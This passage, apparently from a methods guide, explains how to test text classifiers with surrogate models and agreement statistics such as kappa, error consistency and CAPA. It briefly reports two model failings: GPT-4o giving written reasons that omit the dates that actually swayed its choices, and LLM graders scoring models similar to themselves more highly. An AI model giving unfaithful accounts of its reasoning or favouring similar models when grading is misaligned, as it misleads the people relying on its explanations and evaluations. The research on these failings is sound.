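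A test in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) comes closer to fitting a surrogate to a model's predictions. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict when the confidence of a model given only the hypothesis would exceed 0.70. Using single words and negation as features, the regression was right more than 78% of the time on unseen hypotheses. How good that is depends on how often the confidence exceeded 0.70. If it did so for 70% of hypotheses, always answering "yes" would be right 70% of the time.

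### Which features count as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view than Elangovan and colleagues, who allow for reasonable heuristics. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one where no feature is informative by itself. With two labels, this means

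P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

The word "amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, which Gardner and colleagues regard as a fact about how people write reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful when the only aim is to classify reviews accurately, but object to it when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

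Real datasets rarely meet this standard. Gardner and colleagues model the writers' habits by supposing that a writer discards a fraction r of the examples in which a feature occurs with one of the two labels. The probability of the other label, given the feature, then rises from 0.5 to 1/(2 − r), or about 0.56 when r is 0.2. Collecting more examples in the same way does not change this probability, but it makes the difference from 0.5 easier to detect.

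They test for such departures with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative, which is one third for SNLI. After a correction for testing 28,000 words, z has to reach about 5. A word that occurs 100 times therefore needs a share of about 57% to stand out, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The two words with the strongest evidence of a link to "neutral" were "for" and "to", which few testers would have guessed.

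Someone building a surrogate can use this to find candidate words without looking at the classifier's predictions. It shows only that the cues are in the data, so Gardner and colleagues also checked a trained model. They gave ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, single words in place of full examples. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

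Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlation with the label is a poor test of whether a feature is spurious. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, as in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" would also fail among reviewers who dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that all the words are uninformative only if negation is exactly balanced between positive and negative sentences. Nearly every word in real text will therefore correlate with the label, and someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are spurious.

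*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives a way to make that decision, using two probabilities for a feature and a label. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if the feature is replaced in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear if the feature is added to an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a good classifier should ignore it. "Not" in an inference example often has high necessity and low sufficiency. A good classifier has to take account of it, and goes wrong only if it predicts the label from the word regardless of the rest of the text.

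By this standard, the distance between two protein names and the length of a hypothesis are like the director's name. Adding a few words between the protein names, for example, usually leaves the relation intact. Word overlap has high necessity, according to Joshi and colleagues, because replacing shared words with unrelated ones usually destroys an entailment. High agreement with a surrogate that uses distance therefore suggests a possible fault in the classifier, but high agreement with one that uses negation or overlap might come from a classifier that correctly combines these cues with others. Even a perfect classifier would agree somewhat with a surrogate that uses distance, because names that a sentence links tend to be close together.

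### Essay graders and a flexible surrogate

Hemenway and Wolfe's study of essay grading shows how much the results depend on the form of the surrogate. The study used six versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits. Expression covers traits such as development, organization and style, and Conventions covers grammar, mechanics and usage. Pupils in grades 6 and 8 had written about 12,700 responses to each prompt. The networks agreed well with human graders, scoring about 0.78 to 0.89 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily.

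Hemenway and Wolfe fitted four surrogates, all built from the same 61 features, to the networks' grades. R² is the share of the variation in those grades that a surrogate reproduces.

| Surrogate | What it uses | R² across the six networks | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on theory-based composites | Averages of the features in six predefined groups, such as cohesion | 0.33–0.57 | In-sample essays |
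| Regression on clusters | Averages of three to ten groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | In-sample essays |
| Regression on factors | Up to eight factors from a statistical analysis of the features | 0.43–0.86 | In-sample essays |
| Random forest | All 61 features separately | 0.81–0.95 | Held-out essays |

A tester who had stopped at the theory-based composites might have concluded that surface features explain about half of what the networks do, or less. The forest explains far more with the same 61 features. Unlike the regressions, it uses the features separately and can represent thresholds and interactions. Hemenway and Wolfe say they cannot tell which difference accounts for the better fit. A plain linear regression on all 61 features would have helped to separate the two.

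The forest is hard to read because each of its 100 trees can be ten questions deep and have as many as 1,024 endpoints. To find out which features mattered, Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides credit for each prediction among the features. The top feature for all six networks was "cohesion strength", which combines the number of sentences with how many words neighbouring sentences share. "Response completeness", which rises with the number of sentences up to five and then stays constant, also ranked high every time.

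These features measure less than their names suggest. "Analytical sophistication" combines measures of academic vocabulary, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax, and a word counts as sophisticated if it is on a list or has more than eight letters. A program can compute all of this without understanding the essay, so the features are surface patterns. A long, well-connected essay that made no sense could score highly on many of them.

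The networks would not necessarily give such nonsense a high grade. Pupils who write well also tend to write more, use a wider vocabulary and connect their sentences better, so even a grader that judged the writing perfectly would be partly predictable from length and vocabulary. Hemenway and Wolfe fitted their surrogates only to the networks' grades, so their results do not show how well the same forest would predict the human grades. Chlenski and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared language models. Part of the match between two models' outputs seemed to come from both reaching the same answers.

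The results for the two traits are more informative than the overall fit. Expression and Conventions shared between 15 and 18 of their 20 most important features. Hemenway and Wolfe matched the features to the official scoring criteria. Among the top 15 features, the relevant ones accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. The Conventions forests depended mostly on cohesion and completeness, which have little to do with grammar.

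This could mean that the networks were grading grammar partly by how much a pupil wrote. It could also result from weak features, because the grammar measures were crude rules that checked things like repeated punctuation and a few patterns of subject-verb agreement. If the networks responded to grammatical errors that no feature recorded, the forests could only use features that correlated with those errors. One researcher decided which features matched which criteria, and some of the composites were designed around those criteria, so the high figure for Expression is partly a result of those choices. The Conventions result is a good reason to examine those networks further, but a high R² from 61 overlapping features is weak evidence of a shortcut.

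### Why word weights describe attention poorly

A surrogate can fit better if it is more flexible or if its form is closer to the classifier's. BERT, DeBERTa and most current language models are transformers, networks built around attention, an operation that combines information from different words by taking a weighted average. LIME's linear model and Naive Bayes both add up word weights. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers don't match this additive form.

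Their argument starts from a text that repeats one word. If a model adds word weights to get the log-odds of a positive review, and "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, then one "perfect" gives 1.5, two give 3.0 and three give 4.5. A transformer's output stays the same however often the word occurs, because the attention weights sum to one and the average of identical values is that same value. This holds for any number of layers.

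The proof leaves out the information about word position that real transformers receive, which could in principle let them count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues therefore also tested unmodified models. They generated texts from ten words whose weights added up to the log-odds, then trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant however many times "perfect" was repeated. A simpler type of network learned the sum fairly well.

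Their alternative surrogate, SLALOM, gives each word two scores. The value v is the log-odds the word would produce alone, and the importance s determines how much it counts beside other words:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

In an invented example, "perfect" has value 2 and importance 1, "terrible" has value −3 and importance 1, and "the" has value 0.5 and importance −2. "Perfect" and "perfect perfect" both score 2. "Perfect terrible" scores −0.5, the average of the two values. "The perfect" scores 1.93, because "the" receives only about 5% of the weight. Leemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real film review, where "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words outweighed it.

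They tested fidelity by removing up to ten words from a text and predicting how the classifier's output would change. The version of SLALOM designed for this had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. The advantage disappeared when the task was only to rank words by influence. On film reviews, SHAP did equally well on average, so additive explanations can still identify the important words even if they predict the size of their effects badly.

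The mismatch also matters less for a test that compares labels. The denominator of αᵢ is always positive, so with two labels F(t) is positive exactly when Σ exp(s(tᵢ)) · v(tᵢ) is positive, which is an ordinary sum of word weights. A linear surrogate could therefore reproduce every label of a classifier that behaved like SLALOM while getting its probabilities wrong. Naive Bayes may still miss the right weights, because it derives them from word counts without adjusting them to match the classifier.

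Like LIME, SLALOM ignores word order, so it would be no better at detecting whether a classifier relies on the distance between two names. Leemann and colleagues recommend it only for models that use attention or a similar mechanism.

### Features that a language model reports

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, avoid handcrafted features by asking the model under test to supply them. They prompt a language model to classify a text, state a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. After several such requests, the model condenses its factors into five. The researchers then alter the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. After many repetitions they fit a linear model

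p = βᵀw + ε

in which w is the list of altered weights, p is the probability the model states, and β shows how strongly p responds to each weight.

Across four language models from 2024 and 2025 and three tasks, including film reviews and hate speech, the average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, so the linear surrogate left more than half of the variation unexplained in every case. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values partly to texts on which the language model was nearly certain, where its probability hardly moves. They also tested the surrogate on texts that a language model had rewritten so that the factors carried different weight. For the GPT, Gemini and Mistral models, the surrogate predicted the new probabilities with less error than a constant guess.

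They also asked three gastroenterologists whether the factors pushed diagnoses in a sensible direction. The specialists' agreement with the surrogates ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, depending on the language model, compared with 0.635 with each other. This supports the view that the factors are plausible medical reasons, but it doesn't show that the models used them.

Chen and colleagues say they do not test whether the factors caused the answer. During fitting, the text stays the same and only the weights in the prompt change, so the surrogate describes how a model reacts when told what to consider important. Their method, LAMP, also depends on the relevant cue appearing in the model's written reasons. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o's written reasons never mentioned the dates that changed its choices, so LAMP would probably not have included the dates among its features.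 A tester who computed the date as a feature could have found the effect from the predictions alone.

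## Measuring agreement between surrogate and classifier

After fitting the surrogate, the tester measures how well its outputs match the target classifier's on held-out texts. The right measure depends on whether the outputs are labels or numbers. The meaning of a high value depends on how common each label is and how often both models are right.

### Raw agreement and R²

Raw agreement is the share of texts that both models label the same way. Craven and Shavlik called this fidelity. It is easy to understand and works reasonably well when the labels are about equally common.

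Probabilities, log-odds and essay grades rarely match exactly, so for these testers usually report R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for text x, g(x) is the surrogate's, and m is the average of the classifier's outputs. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the classifier's outputs exactly, 0 if it always predicts m, and negative if it does worse than that.

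Some studies report r², the square of the correlation between the two sets of outputs, which ignores differences of scale. Suppose a classifier gives four texts probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a surrogate gives each text half that probability. Then r² is 1, but R² is −0.5 because the surrogate's errors are larger than those from predicting the classifier's mean, 0.5, every time. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels two texts positive and the surrogate labels none positive, so they agree on only half the labels. For a linear regression with a constant term, fitted by ordinary least squares, R² and r² are equal on the texts used for fitting but can differ on held-out texts.

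### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. BioBERT labelled 24 of the 352 texts in the protein test set positive, so a surrogate that ignores the text and always predicts negative matches it on the other 328, or 93%. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, compares what 94 children said about smoking in a questionnaire and in an interview. Their answers agreed 91% of the time. This lower figure is much better evidence of a real match, because about a third of the children said they had never smoked, so always giving the more common answer would have matched much less often.

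Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To get p_e, the tester multiplies the two models' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. The always-"no" surrogate uses "yes" for none of the texts and "no" for all of them, so p_e = 0.068 × 0 + 0.932 × 1 = 0.932. That equals p_o, and κ is 0. For the children's answers, p_e is 0.57 and κ is 0.80.

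The table compares some invented surrogates for the same 24 positive and 328 negative predictions.

| Surrogate's positive labels | Shared with the classifier | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.2% | 0 |
| 24 chosen at random | 1.6 on average | 87.3% on average | 0 on average |
| 24 | 18 | 96.6% | 0.73 |
| 22 | 16 | 96.0% | 0.67 |
| 12 | 12 | 96.6% | 0.65 |

A surrogate that reproduces three quarters of the classifier's positive labels has only 3.4 percentage points more raw agreement than one that labels every text negative, but their kappa values are clearly different.

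*Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012), a guide for medical researchers, explains that Cohen included a chance term in κ because raters may guess when they are unsure. The term, p_e, assumes that they guess on every item, independently, and at rates similar to their overall label frequencies. McHugh considers none of these assumptions justified for human raters. The objection matters less for a surrogate test, which doesn't require assuming that either model guesses. The tester can treat p_e as the agreement expected if the surrogate's labels were shuffled among the texts. If κ is close to zero, the surrogate has learned at most how often to use each label.

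Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ equals the probability that one model copies another's label, if it otherwise draws a label at random using the other model's label frequencies. A κ of 0.73 is what one would expect from a surrogate that copied 73% of the classifier's labels and drew the rest at random.

This interpretation fails if the two models use the labels at different rates. Klein and colleagues show that κ is then the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in rates. The last surrogate in the table behaves as if it copied half of the classifier's labels and labelled everything else "no". Its copying probability is therefore 0.5, but the factor is about 1.3, so its κ is 0.65.

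### Agreement and correlation

Kappa is related to correlation but measures something different, although Elangovan and colleagues call their κ values correlations and McHugh describes κ as a form of correlation coefficient. Kappa counts only matching labels, whereas correlation is high whenever one model's output predicts the other's, even if the outputs are never equal, as with the surrogate that halved every probability. For this reason, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) left correlation out of their comparison of classifiers in *Beyond accuracy*.

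With two labels, κ is usually close to the correlation between the models' labels coded as 0 and 1. The two measures are equal if both models assign each label at the same rate. For the surrogate with 12 positive labels, κ is 0.65 and the correlation is 0.69.

The distinction matters more when the surrogate predicts probabilities. The surrogates for DR-CAML ranked hospital summaries in nearly the right order but made poor yes-or-no decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. κ at that cut-off would have reflected the poor decisions, while a correlation could still have been high. κ is the better measure for studying which label the classifier will output. A tester studying how the classifier's confidence changes from text to text should use R² or r² and say which one.

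### What counts as a high kappa

Elangovan and colleagues describe their results using McHugh's bands. Landis and Koch (1977) had earlier proposed a more lenient set in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| McHugh | | Landis and Koch | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.20 | None | Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.21–0.39 | Minimal | 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.40–0.59 | Weak | 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
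| 0.60–0.79 | Moderate | 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.80–0.90 | Strong | 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Both sets are conventions for human raters. Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms to describe agreement in an example where two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg, which gives a κ of 0.21. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary".

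McHugh's bands are stricter because the stakes are high in health care. If two people disagree about 40% of a set of medical records, many of the records must be wrong, and doctors could change treatments because of the errors. McHugh also squares κ to estimate the share of the data that is reliable, so a κ of 0.60 becomes 36%. The method comes from squaring Pearson's correlation, and McHugh acknowledges that it strictly applies only there.

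Neither reason applies to a surrogate. Its disagreement with the classifier does not mean that a medical record contains an error, and the square of κ does not give the share of predictions that come from surface patterns. Stricter bands guard against overconfidence in studies of human raters, where a high κ is reassuring. But in a surrogate test a high κ warns that the classifier may rely on surface patterns, and stricter bands make that warning sound milder. For example, a κ of 0.73 is "moderate" to McHugh but "substantial" to Landis and Koch. It is better to report κ itself and compare it with the values other surrogates achieve on the same texts.

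### Label frequencies and small numbers

A κ from one dataset may not be comparable with a κ from another. For example, if a surrogate reproduces 90% of the classifier's positive labels and 90% of its negative ones, raw agreement is 90% regardless of how many labels are positive. But κ is 0.80 when half the classifier's labels are positive, and 0.50 when only 6.8% are, as in the protein test set. In the second case, the classifier labels most of the surrogate's positives as negative.

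McHugh describes a laboratory study in which people and a machine looked for the same abnormalities in biological samples. They agreed on 94.2% of the samples, but κ was only 0.555. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 87%, so one result was much more common than the other. McHugh concludes that κ alone is not enough for a laboratory director to judge whether the readings are reliable, and recommends calculating raw agreement as well. A small table of how often each pair of labels occurred is even better, since readers can calculate both measures from it.

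Rare labels also make κ uncertain. In the table of invented surrogates, two fewer shared positives lowered κ from 0.73 to 0.67. McHugh gives the standard error as

SE = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) )

where n is the number of texts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of κ. For the surrogate that shares 18 of 24 positives, which has the same κ as Elangovan and colleagues report for their stacked surrogate on this test set, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.88. McHugh's labels for that range go from "weak" to "strong".

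This formula is Cohen's original approximation. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out that later statisticians found it wrong, although many publications still use it. The corrected formula gives almost the same interval in this example, but it may not in others. The bootstrap is simpler and safer. The tester draws texts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, calculates κ, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting κ values.

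Elangovan and colleagues also report p-values below 0.05 for their κ values. This is evidence that the true κ differs from zero, but not that agreement is high, because in a large sample even a κ of 0.05 can be statistically significant.

### Two accurate models have to agree

The surrogate and the classifier can also agree because both are right, and kappa does not correct for this. As with the essay graders, a surrogate can match a classifier that does its task properly, because the surface patterns predict the right answer fairly well.

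To see how much agreement this produces, suppose the classifier has accuracy p₁, the surrogate has accuracy p₂, and their errors are independent, so the surrogate is no more likely to be wrong on texts that the classifier gets wrong. Both are right on a share p₁·p₂ of the texts. Both are wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and if there are only two labels, they must then give the same wrong one. The expected agreement is

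p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 make errors independently, they should both be right on 72% of the texts and both be wrong on 2%, for an expected agreement of 0.74. Error consistency uses this value as p_e in the formula for κ. If the observed agreement is 0.86, the error consistency is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46.

The table shows the example worked out for 1,000 texts. The κ values are calculated assuming that the two labels are equally common and that each model is equally accurate on both.

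| | Independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the classifier right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the surrogate right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 86% |
| κ | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.46 |

With independent errors, κ is 0.48, which Landis and Koch would call moderate. A tester might take this as a sign that the classifier relies on the surrogate's features, but κ is this high only because both models are often correct. In the observed column, the surrogate makes 80 of the classifier's 100 mistakes, compared with the 20 expected by chance. Good performance on the task is a much weaker explanation for this overlap.

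Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency to study whether image-recognition networks and people solve problems in the same way. They compared 16 networks with people on three kinds of altered pictures, such as silhouettes. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were with other people's. In two of the three experiments, consistency between networks and people was close to zero. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this, because two systems can make the same number of mistakes on different pictures.

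They treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. Two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same sorted list. A surrogate that shares most of the classifier's errors could likewise reach the same wrong labels by a different method. Wrong labels in the answer key also raise error consistency. If an annotator mislabels a text and both models label it correctly, the calculation counts a shared error. A tester should therefore read some of the shared errors before drawing conclusions from them.

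### What error consistency can miss

Unlike κ, error consistency requires true labels, so the tester loses one of the practical advantages of the surrogate test. It can also be misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are truly positive. The classifier correctly labels 60 of them and produces no false positives, while the surrogate labels every text negative. Their accuracies are 0.96 and 0.90, so independent errors would give an agreement of 0.868. They actually agree on 940 texts, which gives an error consistency of 0.55. The score is this high because both models make their errors on the positive texts, even though the surrogate ignores the text and κ is therefore 0.

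A tester can avoid both problems by calculating agreement separately for each true label. Among truly positive texts, answering "yes" is the same as being right, so κ and error consistency are equal if there are two labels. In the example with an always-"no" surrogate, their shared value is 0 for the truly positive texts and undefined for the truly negative ones, because both models label all the negative texts correctly. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, κ falls from 0.72 overall to 0.46 within each true class if the shared errors are spread evenly between the classes.

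A gap in accuracy between the two models also limits error consistency. If the classifier is 90% accurate and the surrogate is 80% accurate, they can agree on at most 90% of the texts. The highest possible error consistency is (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62, so the observed 0.46 is about three quarters of the maximum. If exactly one of the models is perfect, error consistency is 0. Klein and colleagues point out that it is undefined if both are perfect, because there are no errors to compare.

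They also found that published error consistency scores were often too uncertain to support the conclusions people drew from them. They simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, and wider when accuracy was close to 0% or 100%. In those cases, scores from small samples also tended to be too low, because a sample may contain no errors by one of the models.

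Klein and colleagues then calculated intervals for an earlier comparison of 52 image models with people. The intervals of neighboring models in the ranking always overlapped. The broader conclusion, that people's errors were more consistent with one another than with the models' errors, still held.

One recommendation is to use at least 1,000 trials per classifier, with the classifier's accuracy around 75% and not above 90%. Many text classifiers exceed 90% on their own test sets. A tester can add harder texts to get more errors, but the agreement score then applies to the harder collection.

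### More than two labels, and probabilities

Error consistency records only whether each model is right. If the correct label is "entailment" but the classifier predicts "neutral" and the surrogate predicts "contradiction", error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts such cases as disagreement and can also use the models' probabilities.

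CAPA has the same form as κ. It computes the observed agreement for a text by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and adding the products. This is how often the labels would match if one were sampled independently from each model's probabilities. If a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the observed agreement is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. CAPA averages this value over all texts.

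The expected agreement is

p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (C − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct label, and C is the number of labels. Dividing by C − 1 allows for the fact that two wrong answers may differ. If a model returns only labels, the tester gives its chosen label a probability of 1. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 on a three-label task then give an expected agreement of 0.73. With only labels and just two of them, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

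Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models that grade other models' answers. Across nine graders and 39 models, graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after correcting for accuracy. CAPA therefore provided information about the models beyond their accuracy.

CAPA's use of probabilities barely distinguishes the two cases that Goel and colleagues use to motivate it. In the first, two models give the same label probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, so they choose opposite labels although their outputs are nearly identical. In the second, two models choose the same label with very different confidence, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.51. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second. Even two identical models that both give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an observed agreement of only 0.54. A low CAPA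 can therefore mean that the models are unsure, even if they behave alike. The label-only version is easier to interpret for a surrogate test on labels, while R² is better at identifying near-identical outputs when the test compares probabilities.

CAPA's chance term also doesn't account for how common each label is. Goel and colleagues designed it for multiple-choice questions, where an option's position has no consistent meaning from one question to the next. Labels in text classification have fixed meanings and frequencies, so reporting κ or agreement within each true class is still useful.

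### Evidence from Surrogate Fidelity

Correct answers can also inflate measured agreement when a surrogate predicts probabilities or log-odds. Suppose two models each have an average log-odds of +3 when the right answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", with equal numbers of each. Within each group, their log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Across all the questions, the correlation is 0.9 and r² is 0.81, although neither model's log-odds help predict the other's once the right answer is known.

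*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski et al., Meta, 2026) measured this effect by comparing eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all dating from 2024 and 2025. The main tests used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, the study calculated r² between the log-odds that the models gave to the two answers. It used r² because two models may put the same evidence on different scales.

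The r² between Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o was .66 across all questions. When the questions were separated by correct answer, it fell to .42 for one answer and .35 for the other. Much of the agreement therefore came from both models distinguishing "true" questions from "false" ones.

The researchers also tested whether the models relied on the same parts of the prompt. They deleted one sentence at a time, recorded how much each model's log-odds changed, and calculated r² between the changes for each pair of models. The table gives the medians over all 55 pairs.

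| Questions | r² for predictions | r² for the effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Correct answer "false" | .407 | .429 |
| Both models right | .883 | .586 |
| Both right, correct answer "true" | .214 | .559 |
| Both right, correct answer "false" | .197 | .508 |

In all 55 pairs, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on which sentences mattered when all the questions were pooled. Separating the questions by their correct answer removed most of that gap by lowering agreement on predictions. Agreement on which sentences mattered hardly changed, because a sentence's effect is measured by comparing a model's output on the same question with and without that sentence, which cancels out most of the difference between "true" and "false" questions.

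When only the questions that both models got right were included, r² for predictions rose to .883, but among those with the same correct answer it was only about .2. Part of that drop comes from the selection itself. When both models are right and the answer is "true", all the log-odds are on the same side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers r². The low values show that an r² of .883 can come mostly from the separation between two groups of answers, but they do not prove that the models' confidence was almost unrelated.

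Random variation explains little of the disagreement about sentences. Repeat runs of the same models were consistent enough to allow an r² of at least .913 for every pair. The researchers also shuffled the effects among parts of the prompt with the same role and position, keeping the correct answer and both models' answers the same. The median r² after shuffling was .175, so some of the original median of .451 came from the structure of the prompt, especially the large effect of deleting the question. For sentences in the passage alone, the median fell from .404 to .017 after shuffling, which shows that the models did respond to some of the same content.

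Agreement depended on the size of the deletion and on the text. When the researchers deleted single words, the median r² for the effects fell to .168. In the third of prompts where Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended most on a single sentence, the same passage sentence was most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. An average over a whole collection can hide differences this large.

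Pairs of models that agreed more on predictions nearly always agreed more on the effects of deletions, with a rank correlation of .94 across the 55 pairs. A tester choosing among several surrogates could reasonably start with the one whose predictions match best. But the median agreement on predictions, .718, would have been a poor estimate of how often the models relied on the same sentences.

The surrogates in this study were language models not fitted to imitate their targets, so the r² values are not a benchmark for a simple surrogate. But the effect of pooling is arithmetic, so it applies to any two models that can both tell the classes apart.

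### What to report

When the test compares labels, the tester should report κ with the table of label pairs, so that readers can see how many positives κ depends on. In the example with 1,000 texts, κ is 0.72, with a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.76. If true labels are available, the tester should also report κ within each true class, which is 0.46 in that example, and the number of the classifier's errors that the surrogate reproduces.

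The surrogate reproduced 80 of the classifier's 100 errors, compared with an expected 20 if the two models' errors were independent. The 95% interval for that share is about 71% to 87%. If the classifier had made only 20 errors and the surrogate had shared 16 of them, the interval would widen to 58% to 92%. With more than two labels, an error should count as shared only if both models gave the same wrong label. If the texts have no true labels, annotating a few hundred chosen at random may be enough for a rough estimate, unless the classifier makes very few errors.

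For a surrogate that predicts numbers, R² within each true class serves the same purpose. Reporting the overall R² beside it lets readers see how much of the fit comes from telling the classes apart.

When several examples come from the same source, such as protein pairs from one abstract, a bootstrap that treats them as independent gives too narrow an interval. The tester should resample whole abstracts, just as Chlenski and colleagues resampled whole prompts instead of single sentences. Resampling only the held-out texts also leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the surrogate. To include it, the tester can refit the surrogate on resampled training texts each time, which takes little compute because the surrogate is simple and the classifier's predictions are already saved.

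## Comparing a surrogate of the predictions with a surrogate of the labels

A single κ between a surrogate and a classifier is not enough to tell whether the classifier relies on a surface pattern or gives correct answers that happen to follow it. In the example of the two firms' emails, the signature indicates the right label for 900 of the 1,000 emails, so a classifier that ignored the signature and labelled every email correctly would still have a κ of 0.80 with a signature-based surrogate.

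To find out how much of a surrogate's agreement with the classifier the labels account for, the tester can fit two surrogates with the same features: a prediction surrogate, fitted to the classifier's outputs, and a label surrogate, fitted to the true labels. The table shows hypothetical results for three invented email classifiers, using signature-based surrogates of both kinds.

| Classifier | κ of prediction surrogate with predictions | κ of label surrogate with labels |
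|---|---|---|
| Uses only the signature | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Always right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the signature | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The label surrogate's κ is the same for every classifier because it depends only on the emails. Two of the classifiers have the same accuracy, 90%, but the prediction surrogate copies one perfectly and the other rather badly. If a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the features, its predictions should be harder to predict than the labels, so it is a warning sign if they are easier to predict.

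### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used this design on tabular data to audit risk scores, such as a borrower's estimated chance of default. The auditor needs each case's features, score and actual outcome, but doesn't have to query the model that produced the scores. One surrogate, the "mimic model", learns to predict the score by minimising mean squared error, and the other, the "outcome model", learns to predict the outcome.

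Both surrogates use the same features, the same cases and the same type of model. If both also fit well, a difference between them probably reflects a difference between the scores and the outcomes. Tan and colleagues compare the surrogates feature by feature, which limits the choice of model. They point out that there is no obvious way to compare two decision trees, two random forests or two neural networks. They chose iGAM, a model that adds up separate contributions:

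output = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is a curve showing how much one feature adds at each of its values, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. To compare the surrogates, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's. If being 25 adds 0.6 to the mimic model's output and 0.4 to the outcome model's, the score assigns that age 0.2 more risk than the outcomes justify.

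The subtraction makes sense only if the scores and outcomes are on the same scale. The Chicago police's score for involvement in a shooting, for example, had little relation to the outcome below 350 and a steep one above it. Tan and colleagues transformed such scores so that they rose in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. They also fitted both surrogates to many resampled sets of cases and calculated a 95% interval for each difference:

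(s − o) ± 1.96 · √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2Cov(s, o))

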